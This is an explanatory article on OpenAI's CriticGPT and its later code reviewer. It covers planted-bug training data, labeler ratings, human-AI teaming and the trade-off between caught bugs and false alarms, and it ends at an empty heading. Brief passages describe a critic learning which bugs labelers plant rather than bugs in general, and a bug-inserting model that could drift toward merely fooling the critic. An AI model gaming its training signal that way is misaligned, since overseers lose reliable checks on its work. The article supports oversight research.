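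The team then trained the critic against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO limits how much the critic can change in each update. The full version of CriticGPT also uses Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates several candidate critiques and uses the reward model to help select one.

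### Why a known bug makes ratings more reliable

A labeler who compares critiques of ordinary code first has to work out what is wrong with the code. They may be unable to check an obscure claim about a Python library, and they may miss a serious bug if all the critiques miss it. They may then choose the critique that is better written. Many ordinary answers also have no serious bug, so ratings of their critiques do little to teach a critic how to find one. With tampered code, the labeler already knows about at least one serious bug and can see at once which critiques mention it.

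McAleese and colleagues found that labelers agreed with each other more on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or reported a bug that didn't exist. Labelers often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for poorly rated ChatGPT code without a description of a known bug. They agreed significantly more on tampered code, where they had such a description.

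The description may not account for all of this improvement, because the planted bugs were also more severe on average, which makes it easier for labelers to agree that a critique should have mentioned them. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Knowing about the planted bug helps a labeler judge whether a critique found it, but not whether the critique's other claims are true. ChatGPT's answer may also have contained other bugs that the labeler never noticed.

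To test whether tampering mattered for the critic, the team trained versions only on ratings of unmodified code. These versions did much worse on both planted bugs and ChatGPT's own bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspected that disagreement among labelers had made the reward model worse. But if the team simply left out the tampered answers, these versions also had fewer than half as many answers to learn from, which could explain part of the drop. The evidence is also weaker than for the main results because GPT-4, not people, judged the critiques.

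In a second test, OpenAI examined whether training on critiques was better than more of ChatGPT's usual training. The production version of ChatGPT was a poor comparison because it had received much more data and compute than CriticGPT. The team therefore trained another version on a subset of ChatGPT's usual data, with settings and a training time closer to CriticGPT's. Even without the search procedure, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. This is good evidence that the critique data helped and that the benefit extended beyond planted bugs.

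### How labelers scored critiques

Labelers answered several questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7, because a single rating would hide the difference between accuracy and usefulness. For example, a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim is probably more useful than one that makes only two minor complaints, both true.

| Measure | Question | 1 means | 7 means |
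|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion | Does the critique point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Comprehensiveness | Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | Problems missing | All problems mentioned |
| Nitpicks | Does it contain at least one? | No | Yes |
| Hallucinated bugs | Does it report at least one problem that doesn't exist? | No | Yes |
| Overall rating | How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

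Labelers also rated how concise each critique was and explained their ratings in writing. A more experienced labeler reviewed a random sample of each person's tasks, with a median of 14% reviewed per person.

For the first four measures, a 4 means "I'm unsure", so the scale mostly records how confident the labeler is in a yes-or-no answer. A critique with five hallucinated bugs can get the same score as a critique with one. A longer critique is more likely to mention the known bug and all the severe problems, but it is also more likely to contain at least one nitpick or hallucinated bug.

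Labelers saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. In the evaluations, nobody rated their own critiques. The researchers counted how often one source scored higher than another. If critique A got a 1 for comprehensiveness and critique B got a 2, B won that comparison. This reduces noise, because a strict labeler may give lower scores than a lenient one but still rank the critiques in the same order. However, it also counts a narrow win as much as a clear one.

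To summarise the comparisons, McAleese and colleagues used Elo scores, a system best known from chess. If critics A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated probability that a labeler prefers a critique by A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For example, if A's score is 100 points higher than B's, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A's probability of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. The researchers chose the scores that best fitted all the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

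### An example: keeping users out of other folders

One of the paper's examples shows why a single critique can do well on one measure and badly on another. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file for the user only if the file is inside the folder `/safedir`. It comes from a 2022 study by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, in which they gave it to 47 people, most of them students. Only 12% of those with an AI assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without. The assistant's code often checked only whether the path began with `/safedir`.

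ChatGPT's answer to the task used a similar check. In simplified form, it was:

```python
path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("Access denied")
```

The first line turns the path into a full one and resolves steps such as `..`, which means "go up one folder". A request for `/safedir/../etc/passwd` therefore becomes `/etc/passwd`, which the function rejects. But `startswith` only compares characters, so `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` passes the check because it also begins with `/safedir`, and the function opens a file from a different folder.

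CriticGPT correctly pointed out that users could exploit the check with similarly named folders. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a page of documentation for its code-scanning tool, describes the same mistake in Java and gives it a security severity of 9.3. CriticGPT suggested using the function `commonpath`, which finds the deepest folder that two paths share. For `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` and `/safedir`, the result is `/`, so the program can detect that the file is outside `/safedir`. The documentation of Python's *os.path* module calls a related function, which compares paths one character at a time, "not secure" and recommends `commonpath` instead.

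In the same comment, CriticGPT correctly warned about symbolic links, files that point to another location. If `/safedir/notes` is a link to a file elsewhere, the path looks safe but leads out of the folder. The function CriticGPT suggested, `commonpath`, doesn't solve this alone because it only compares the text of the paths. The program first has to follow the links, for example with `realpath`, which Python's documentation says eliminates any symbolic links in a path. CriticGPT also mentioned using "a more robust method" but didn't name one. By the standard of Perry and colleagues, a solution that handles `..` but not symbolic links is only partially secure. A labeler who asks only whether the critique mentioned the vulnerability could still give it a 7, even though `commonpath` leaves part of the vulnerability in place.

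CriticGPT also commented on other issues in the same answer, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the severity of some of them. For example, it wrote that the code's error handling could lead to "undefined behavior or security risks", and it ended by saying that the issues "must be addressed". A labeler who trusted the critique's tone would struggle to tell the serious vulnerability from the lesser complaints, which is why OpenAI measured nitpicks separately.

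### Inserted and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested critics on two sets of code with known bugs. The inserted bugs came from tampering with answers held out from training. The detected bugs were ChatGPT's own, found during normal labeling when someone gave the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. For both sets, the labelers who rated critiques saw the original description of the bug.

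Inserted bugs were harder to find than detected ones. People reviewing the code without help wrote comprehensive critiques less often when the bug had been inserted. Labelers also rated inserted bugs as more severe. Detected bugs were more realistic, but a person had already caught each of them.

The way OpenAI selected the bugs may have affected comparisons between people and models. Labelers were more likely to submit an inserted bug if a critic had missed it, which makes the inserted set harder for critics. ChatGPT had missed many of these bugs, so the set may also exaggerate CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT. The set of detected bugs excludes every bug that the original labeler missed, so it favours people, as did the 2022 comparison of model and human critiques. A result that holds on both sets is more convincing than a result on only one.

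For most of the project, the team measured progress mainly by how often a critic caught inserted bugs. The drawback was that, relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search procedure did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones. According to McAleese and colleagues, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. Training had taught it which kinds of bugs labelers insert as well as how to find bugs in general.

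### Short programs and artificial bugs

The tampered answers were short, averaging about 400 tokens, and 95% had no more than 660. Each was a single block of Python, so CriticGPT never had to trace the effects of a change across several files. Each of its comments refers to a quoted passage, which suits bugs that sit in one place. Complex bugs in real software can be spread over many lines and may be difficult to explain this way, and McAleese and colleagues did not test such bugs.

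OpenAI's researchers considered the difference between inserted and natural bugs a key limitation. Later work suggests that inserted bugs can make a critic look either worse or better than it is. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. For 42 designs, he had both a real bug made by a language model and a bug inserted by an automatic edit, such as a swapped operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). One explanation he offers is that an automatic edit changes a single visible symbol, while a real bug is part of code that a model generated to look right. By contrast, OpenAI's inserted bugs were harder to catch than the detected natural ones, probably because people had designed them to be subtle and had tested them against a critic.

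McAleese and colleagues also favoured Leike's idea of having models plant the flaws, but left it to future work. Others have since trained models to insert bugs, though mainly to teach AI systems to fix code. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code back into the buggy version. One variant describes the intended bug in words before editing the code, the opposite of the order OpenAI's labelers followed. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) instead ask an AI system to add a feature to a program and collect the bugs it introduces by accident. Models trained on 1,200 of their bugs did 2% better than models trained on 3,000 from other datasets.

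Difficulty alone is a poor guide to whether a bug is useful. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to insert bugs and to fix them. They rewarded it for inserting bugs that it could fix in some attempts but not all, which resembles OpenAI's rule that a critic should miss a bug at least once in three attempts. As training went on, the bugs became harder but less realistic, and the model got better at fixing artificial bugs but worse at fixing those written by people.

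Choi and colleagues improved the results by mixing 900 reference bugs into the training and rewarding the model for inserting bugs that resembled them. This raised the share of bugs the model fixed, averaged across four sources of bugs, by 7 percentage points over the original method. Fixing code with test results available is a different task from writing critiques, but a model trained to insert bugs for a critic could drift in the same way if it were rewarded only for fooling the critic.

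## Did CriticGPT help people find more bugs?

Labelers who used CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques of code than labelers who worked alone, and other labelers preferred the assisted critiques about 60% of the time. CriticGPT clearly found bugs that labelers missed, but its own critiques were about as comprehensive as the assisted ones, so it is less clear what the labelers added.

McAleese and colleagues made three comparisons that are easy to confuse because all three gave results slightly above 60% on detected bugs. Detected bugs are ChatGPT's own mistakes that a labeler had already caught.

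| Comparison on detected bugs | Preference rate | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a labeler | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
| Labeler with CriticGPT over a labeler alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |

The preference rate is how often labelers gave the first critique the higher overall rating, so 50% would mean no difference. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%. They extend about one standard error to each side, like the error bars in the 2022 paper, and make the results look more precise than 95% intervals would. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals. These wider intervals all exclude 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three results. They also overlap heavily, so the small differences between the rows mean little.

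### CriticGPT against labelers

The labelers who reviewed the code came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, typically because the task was broken or not in English. Labelers in the 2022 experiment had stopped after about six minutes, so haste is a less likely reason for the bugs that labelers missed in the CriticGPT study.

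Labelers caught roughly a quarter of the bugs that other labelers had inserted, while CriticGPT caught roughly 85% and ChatGPT fell in between. These figures are estimates from the paper's bar chart, which prints no exact values. Labelers who compared critiques on these bugs preferred CriticGPT's to a person's more than 80% of the time, versus 62.8% for detected bugs. On the Elo scale, 80% corresponds to a lead of about 240 points and 62.8% to about 90.

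Part of that difference probably comes from how OpenAI chose the bugs, since the detected set favours people and CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs. But CriticGPT did better on both sets, so the choice of bugs can't explain its whole lead.

McAleese and colleagues read the labelers' critiques to find out why they did worse, and give three reasons, starting with the most important:

1. Labelers made fewer comments when they had no help from a model.
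2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the inserted bugs were very hard to spot.

Some of the gap in catch rates may reflect how much labelers thought they were supposed to write. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention any particular bug, and CriticGPT commented on four passages per answer on average. A labeler who stops after finding one serious problem may be able to find a second. The paper doesn't report a test in which labelers had to write as many comments as CriticGPT.

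The result is also limited to these particular labelers. McAleese and colleagues think it is "surely possible" to find people who could outperform the models, but regard their labelers as representative of the experienced ones who worked on ChatGPT and CriticGPT. They are the right comparison for OpenAI's purpose because their ratings train the model. But the result doesn't show that CriticGPT was better than a specialist reviewing code in a library they use every day.

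Neither set contained the bugs that matter most for oversight, which are mistakes a model makes naturally and reviewers miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer by using human-verified bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Reviewers had caught some of these bugs before the project accepted the change and missed others, which were found later. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the missed ones in its five most important comments.

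The 64.2% is good evidence that a critic can find bugs that people have overlooked in practice. It is lower than the 79.6%, which suggests that bugs people miss tend to be harder for models too. Models may have seen some of these public projects during training, and they did markedly worse on a company's private code. But the best result across both kinds of bug rose in five months from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5.

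### What the 60% figure means

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said that people who use it to review code "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Later in the post, OpenAI explained that a second labeler preferred the assisted critique in more than 60% of comparisons. The first statement is easy to misread as a 60% improvement. heise online's *CriticGPT*, for example, reported a "60 percent improvement in error avoidance".

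A preference rate of 60% means that labelers prefer the assisted critique in 60 comparisons out of 100 and the unassisted one in 40. With no benefit from assistance, the split would be 50 to 50. If ties count as half a win, as in the paper's Elo scores, 20 wins and 80 ties also give 60%. The rate differs from a 60% improvement, which would mean something like finding 16 bugs instead of 10. It doesn't measure how much better the assisted critiques were, because a critique can win a comparison by identifying one more security hole or just by having one clearer sentence.

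TechRadar's *New OpenAI GPT-4 service will help spot errors in ChatGPT coding suggestions* mistakenly credited the 60% to CriticGPT itself rather than to people using it. Two other results are easy to confuse because both round to 63%. The paper's abstract gives the rate at which labelers preferred model-written critiques to human ones, while OpenAI's post gives the rate at which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

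### What did the person add?

In the experiment with assisted labelers, the review form was pre-filled with CriticGPT's critique. Labelers could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited comments or added their own.

Labelers assisted by CriticGPT produced substantially more comprehensive critiques than unassisted labelers, on both inserted and detected bugs, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT alone. This is unsurprising given how labelers used the form, since deleting comments can't add a bug that CriticGPT missed. Deleting comments can remove false claims, and the assisted critiques contained fewer of them than CriticGPT's.

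The paper's summary of preference rates doesn't compare assisted labelers with CriticGPT directly, but both were compared with unassisted labelers. Applying the Elo formula to those two results gives an estimate that labelers would prefer CriticGPT's own critique to the assisted one about 52% or 53% of the time, which is nearly even. So the labelers' corrections apparently didn't make the critiques much more useful overall, at least as other labelers judged them.

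This is a common result. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues include CriticGPT among the examples because it beat individual people, but a person working with it didn't beat CriticGPT alone. That fairly summarizes the results on comprehensiveness but leaves out the reduction in false claims.

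People should in principle have had something to add, because they and models notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 proposed code changes with human reviews. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that people had. It also raised many issues that people had not, about 40% of which were meaningful. Two reviewers with so little overlap could find far more together than either could alone, if each did a full review.

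Seeing a model's review first may stop people from doing a full review themselves. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers inserted 48 problems, ranging from poor documentation to logic bugs, into small Java and Python programs. Each developer reviewed programs under different conditions, starting from scratch, from a review by GPT-4, or from a review that listed every inserted problem, which they believed a model had also written.

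Developers who started from nothing found a median of 50% of the inserted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review also ended up with 50%, but that review had already listed 42% on average, so they added very little. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and focused on the lines it had pointed to, which made different people's reviews of the same program more alike. Their reviews contained more issues (11.8 versus 7.7), but the extra ones were mostly minor. Developers who received the complete list usually submitted all of it. They took as long as the others because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

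This can be reconciled with OpenAI's finding that help made critiques more comprehensive if an assisted review is mostly as good as the review it starts from. GPT-4's reviews were no better than what the developers could do alone, so they brought no gain. The complete list was much better, and so were the reviews that started from it. CriticGPT was much better than OpenAI's labelers at finding inserted bugs, so labelers who kept most of its comments did better too. However, the study by Tufano and colleagues is small. It estimates the effect of GPT-4's reviews at almost exactly zero, but the true effect could have been to halve or double the odds of finding a problem.

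Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own comments. The person would then search the whole program without knowing where the model had looked, and could afterwards add any problems they had missed. OpenAI's labelers saw the critique from the start, so its experiment doesn't measure how much they would have contributed if they had reviewed the program first.

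Another option is to use people only where they are likely to do better than the model. Jain and colleagues tried this in their study of whether sentences were true. Their AI rater was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while the majority verdict of several people was right about 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, though, people did better, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the cases:

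overall gain = 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had collected. This was an improvement on the AI alone, whereas labelers working with CriticGPT did not improve on CriticGPT's comprehensiveness. The improvement depended on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its mistakes. A verdict on one sentence comes with a single confidence score, but a critic would need such a score for bugs it hadn't mentioned.

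### CriticGPT against ChatGPT

The remaining comparison, between CriticGPT and ChatGPT, shows what OpenAI gained by training a critic instead of asking ChatGPT for a critique. McAleese and colleagues gave both models the same prompt, which they had adjusted by hand so that ChatGPT would follow the required format. Labelers preferred CriticGPT's critiques of detected bugs in 62.7% of comparisons. OpenAI attributes this partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and invented problems. CriticGPT's critiques were also more comprehensive on both sets of bugs.

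CriticGPT differed from ChatGPT in its training, and its full version also searched through 28 samples for each answer before settling on a critique. To study the training alone, McAleese and colleagues trained models of several sizes and left out the search. The larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and at each size the trained critic missed fewer than ChatGPT did. The researchers estimated that for ChatGPT to match the trained critic without critique training, its underlying model would have to be large enough to need about 30 times the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4.

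That is a striking number, since pretraining is the most expensive way to buy the same improvement, but McAleese and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. The largest model in the series was GPT-4 itself, so the estimate extends the trend far beyond anything they had measured. It is also very sensitive to the slope of the trend. Suppose the chance of missing a bug falls by the same amount, s, with each tenfold increase in computing power, and ChatGPT's chance exceeds the critic's by g. Then

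required increase = 10^(g/s)

An increase of 30 times means that g/s is about 1.48. If the slope were 20% shallower, the answer would be about 70 times, and if it were 20% steeper, about 17 times.

The estimate also applies only to inserted bugs, the kind that made up most of CriticGPT's training. On detected bugs, the version without search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT because it made fewer but more accurate claims, so there was no gain in comprehensiveness for a larger model to match. The 30-fold figure is best read as a sign that a modest amount of specialised training can help as much as a large increase in scale on the task it targets, rather than as a general conversion rate between the two.

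### Comparison with the 2022 critic

Both of OpenAI's papers found that critics helped labelers, but they used different measures. Saunders and colleagues found that labelers wrote about 50% more critiques with help. McAleese and colleagues found that labelers preferred the assisted critique 60% of the time, and also measured whether that critique left out a severe problem. These results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show whether the benefit grew or shrank between 2022 and 2024.

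The papers also report different measurements for planted flaws, though these seem a better basis for comparison. In 2022, the team measured how many planted flaws labelers found with and without help, while the main catch rates for CriticGPT compare unassisted labelers with models working alone. The labelers in 2022 checked a paragraph against a passage, whereas those in the CriticGPT study reviewed code.

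In 2022, labelers judged human critiques helpful more often than the model's, but in 2024 they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, even on detected bugs. OpenAI's critique models had gone from weaker than the labelers they assisted to stronger, at least on short pieces of code.

Stronger critiques did not yet help labelers choose better between answers, which RLHF relies on. The 2022 study found no clear improvement when labelers used critiques to compare two summaries, and an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help labelers tell correct solutions to programming-contest problems from incorrect ones.

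## How many false alarms come with catching more bugs?

CriticGPT's critiques contained many more false alarms than people's, though fewer than ChatGPT's. OpenAI could make CriticGPT report more or fewer problems without retraining it, but didn't know which setting would be best for RLHF. Labelers who edited CriticGPT's critiques removed some of the false alarms while keeping the critiques about as comprehensive, a combination the model alone didn't achieve at any setting. For the code reviewer deployed in 2025, OpenAI accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms.

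### Why longer critiques have more of both

McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that a longer list of problems is more likely to include any particular bug, but also more likely to include a spurious claim (a nitpick or a hallucinated bug).

Suppose each comment has a 25% chance of naming the known bug and a 30% chance of being spurious, whatever the other comments are.

| Comments in the critique | Chance that it names the bug | Chance of at least one spurious claim |
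|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 44% | 51% |
| 4 | 68% | 76% |
| 8 | 90% | 94% |

Each comment has a 70% chance of being sound, both in the longest critique and in the shortest, which has only one comment. But OpenAI's rating form recorded only whether a critique contained any spurious claims, not how many, so the longest critique looks three times as bad. Comparisons between critiques of different lengths therefore reflect length as well as accuracy.

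Later comments usually add less than the first ones. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, AI reviewers ranked their comments by severity. For bugs that human reviewers had also caught, Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first comment 48.3% of the time, in its first five 79.6% of the time and in its first ten 86.0% of the time, so the second five comments added only 6.4 percentage points.

Length is only one cause. McAleese and colleagues also found that models which hallucinated bugs more often caught more real ones. A likely reason is that a critic is unsure about many possible bugs and needs a confidence threshold for reporting them. If it reports only those it rates at least 90% likely to be real, it raises few false alarms but omits a real bug it rates at 40%. Lowering the threshold catches more real bugs but raises more false alarms. To reduce both missed bugs and false alarms, the critic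 has to get better at telling real bugs from imagined ones.

### What the false alarms looked like

In two of the paper's samples, sound and spurious comments appear side by side. Both samples used the same task, which was to write one Python function that encrypts a string and another that decrypts it. The answers came from participants in the study by Perry and colleagues.

The first answer used the PyCryptodome library. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the code computed an authentication tag, which would let the recipient detect changes to the message, and then discarded it. It also criticised the name under which the code imported the library, and claimed that the preferred name was different. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. It is probably the comment about the name, because the library's developers publish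 it under both names. But that comment also warned of a conflict with an older, insecure library, which can happen if someone installs both. A labeler who had never used PyCryptodome would have to look all of this up.

In the second answer, CriticGPT correctly flagged a bug in the decryption function, which returned raw bytes instead of the original string. It also flagged the encryption function for not handling non-string input, although the task had specified a string.

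### People, models and teams

Labelers who worked alone made by far the fewest spurious claims. CriticGPT made many more, but substantially fewer than ChatGPT. Labelers who started from CriticGPT's critique made fewer than CriticGPT but more than labelers who worked alone. McAleese and colleagues publish these rates as bar charts without exact values and describe CriticGPT's own rate as "still quite high".

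Labelers make fewer spurious claims partly because they write fewer comments. To separate accuracy from length, the researchers generated CriticGPT critiques of different lengths for the detected bugs and plotted how comprehensive they were against how well they avoided spurious claims. The more comprehensive the critiques were, the more spurious claims they contained. Assisted labelers' critiques contained fewer spurious claims than equally comprehensive critiques from CriticGPT alone.

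Labelers achieved this mainly by deleting comments. Suppose CriticGPT makes four comments, two about real bugs and two spurious. If the model has to cut two and can't tell which are real, it keeps one of each on average, so precision stays at 50% and half the real bugs go unreported. If a labeler instead recognises and deletes just one spurious comment, two of the remaining three are real, so precision rises to 67% with no real bug lost. Labelers can spot spurious comments because, unlike the critic, they can run the code or look up how a library behaves.

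OpenAI acknowledges that labelers sometimes made mistakes after seeing hallucinated bugs. Another labeler from the same pool decided whether a reported bug was hallucinated, so a false claim plausible enough to fool both labelers would have counted as real, and an obscure but true claim might have counted as hallucinated. Labelers also agreed less about spurious claims than about known bugs, so the false-alarm rates are less reliable than the catch rates.

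### Force Sampling Beam Search

The researchers varied the length of the critiques with Force Sampling Beam Search, a procedure that Trębacz proposed. A beam search builds an output in stages and keeps only the best few candidates at each stage. This one forces the critic to keep looking for problems, then uses the reward model to choose which critique to show. McAleese and colleagues call each passage that CriticGPT quotes a highlight.

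1. The program writes the marker that opens a quotation, so the model has to pick a passage and criticise it. The program samples 4 continuations.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best 2.
3. The program removes the signal with which the model ended each critique, along with any closing paragraph that contains no highlight. It then opens another quotation and samples 4 continuations for each of the 2 critiques, which makes 8.
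4. The program scores these 8, keeps the best 2 and extends them again, until it has completed 4 rounds.

The first round yields 4 critiques and each of the other three yields 8, for a total of

4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28

All 28 remain candidates, including short ones from the first round. The program picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + modifier × number of highlights

The modifier sets how much each additional highlight is worth. Suppose one critique has 2 highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and another has 5 highlights and a reward score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the first critique scores higher overall, 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the second scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. They tie at 0.2, because the second critique's reward score is 0.6 lower and it has 3 more highlights, a difference of 0.2 per highlight.

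McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which led CriticGPT to produce averages of 2, 3, 4 and 5 highlights. Most of the paper's results use the setting that averaged 4. Anyone who runs the critic can change the modifier without retraining, but changing the critic's behavior through training would require another round of reinforcement learning.

The search can only choose among critiques that the model proposes. When the researchers applied it to ChatGPT with the same reward model, ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. They averaged 4 to 7 highlights depending on the search setting, and the low end matched CriticGPT's usual number. This suggests that CriticGPT's precision came partly from its training and not from the search alone.

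### The best balance for RLHF

Without the search, CriticGPT was much more precise than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive on detected bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to its caution and partly to its training with less computing power. The second reason is plausible because CriticGPT was both more precise and more comprehensive than the version of ChatGPT with similarly limited training. Adding the search restored the lost comprehensiveness.

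The researchers did not know which point on the curve would be best for RLHF. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings with the critic at each of several settings, train a model on each set and compare the models. They considered this too expensive.

The labelers' ratings of critiques don't settle the question either, because they show how much labelers disliked a missed bug compared with a false alarm, which may differ from what produces the best training data. A missed bug leads a labeler to rate a faulty answer too highly, and a false alarm that the labeler believes leads them to mark down a sound one. A false alarm does the most harm when the critic keeps repeating it, so two critics with the same false-alarm rate could do very different amounts of damage. If labelers kept accepting complaints like the one about input that isn't a string, ChatGPT would learn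 to fill its code with needless checks.

### Precision first

OpenAI accepted modestly lower recall in exchange for higher precision in the code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025. Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because they are impractical, and that developers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. The team therefore raised recall only as far as it could while keeping the reviewer reliable.

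They express the aim as a formula for the value of a comment. If p is the probability that the comment is right, then

value = p × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The post gives no values for the costs, so suppose that a correct comment saves a developer 60 minutes of later debugging, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15, for instance on an unnecessary fix. The comment is worth making if

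60p − 10 − 15(1 − p) > 0

This simplifies to 75p > 25, so the comment pays only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The threshold depends heavily on what is at stake:

| Time saved if the comment is right | Required chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Never worth making |
| 20 minutes | 71% |
| 60 minutes | 33% |
| 10 hours | 4% |

By this reasoning, a reviewer should report a possible security hole even if it is probably a false alarm, but should not mention a trivial problem, even one that is certainly real. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, where pointing out the mistake takes more attention than it saves.

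The time needed to check a comment matters just as much and is hard to predict. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said she had several times thought one of its comments on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour of investigation that it was right. A comment that saves an hour is never worth making if it takes an hour to check. The very experienced software engineers OpenAI hired to judge the reviewer's comments also found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs.

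### How the reviewer works

CriticGPT saw one short block of Python. Most earlier tools for reviewing larger projects received only the diff (the lines a change adds or removes), perhaps with a little surrounding code. This makes the review fast, but a change can look correct by itself and still break something elsewhere. Suppose a developer changes the earlier median function so that it returns `None` for an empty list. The diff looks like an improvement, but if another file adds 1 to the result, the program will now crash there with a different error from the one it was written to handle. A reviewer that sees only the diff can miss this, or it can guess that such a file exists and raise a false alarm if the guess is wrong.

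OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository (all of the project's files) and run code to test a suspicion. Trębacz and colleagues had people judge several versions' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With a standard prompt and only the diff, GPT-5 made many important comments but raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training specifically for code review made GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model for programming, even less likely to make incorrect or unimportant comments.

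These changes improved both precision and recall. Developers can separately trade one for the other with written instructions, where CriticGPT used a modifier. They can ask the reviewer for only the most critical and certain problems, or for as many findings as possible. They can also put these instructions in a file in the repository, so that code for a payment system gets a stricter review than a prototype.

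A model may rarely use a tool it has. Yang and colleagues recorded what ten models did while reviewing code changes, and found that the models mostly read and searched code and rarely ran any. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%.

### What the deployment figures measure

OpenAI runs the reviewer on every internal pull request, a proposed code change that others can examine before it is added to the project. When the reviewer comments, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. More than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

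The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on code written by people. This could be because the reviewer is less accurate on model-written code, or because people care less about fixing code they didn't write.

The 52.7% figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because a developer may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment, especially as Codex often helps with the change, or may agree with a comment but decide the problem isn't worth fixing. Positive reactions come only from developers who bother to react. The number of pull requests shows how widely people use the reviewer, but a free or convenient tool can be popular without being accurate.

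None of these figures include bugs the reviewer didn't comment on, so they can improve when the reviewer misses more bugs. Suppose the reviewer is considering two comments, with a 90% and a 50% chance of being right. Using the time estimates above, the first is worth 42.5 minutes and the second 12.5. Making both is better for the developer, because together they are worth 55 minutes. But if the reviewer drops the second, the average value per comment rises from 27.5 to 42.5 minutes, and the share of comments that lead to a change probably rises too. Trębacz raised this kind of problem in her talk, warning that relying on available metrics could favour what OpenAI can measure over what matters most.

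The post offers two pieces of evidence about missed bugs. OpenAI saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, but the post gives no numbers, and the coding models were improving at the same time. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on problems that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with far less computation than it took to write the code. Additional computation mostly reduced false alarms. With less computation, the reviewer's recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. As Trębacz and colleagues point out, this test includes only problems already identified, so it can't measure what both versions miss.

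### Outside measurements of accepted comments

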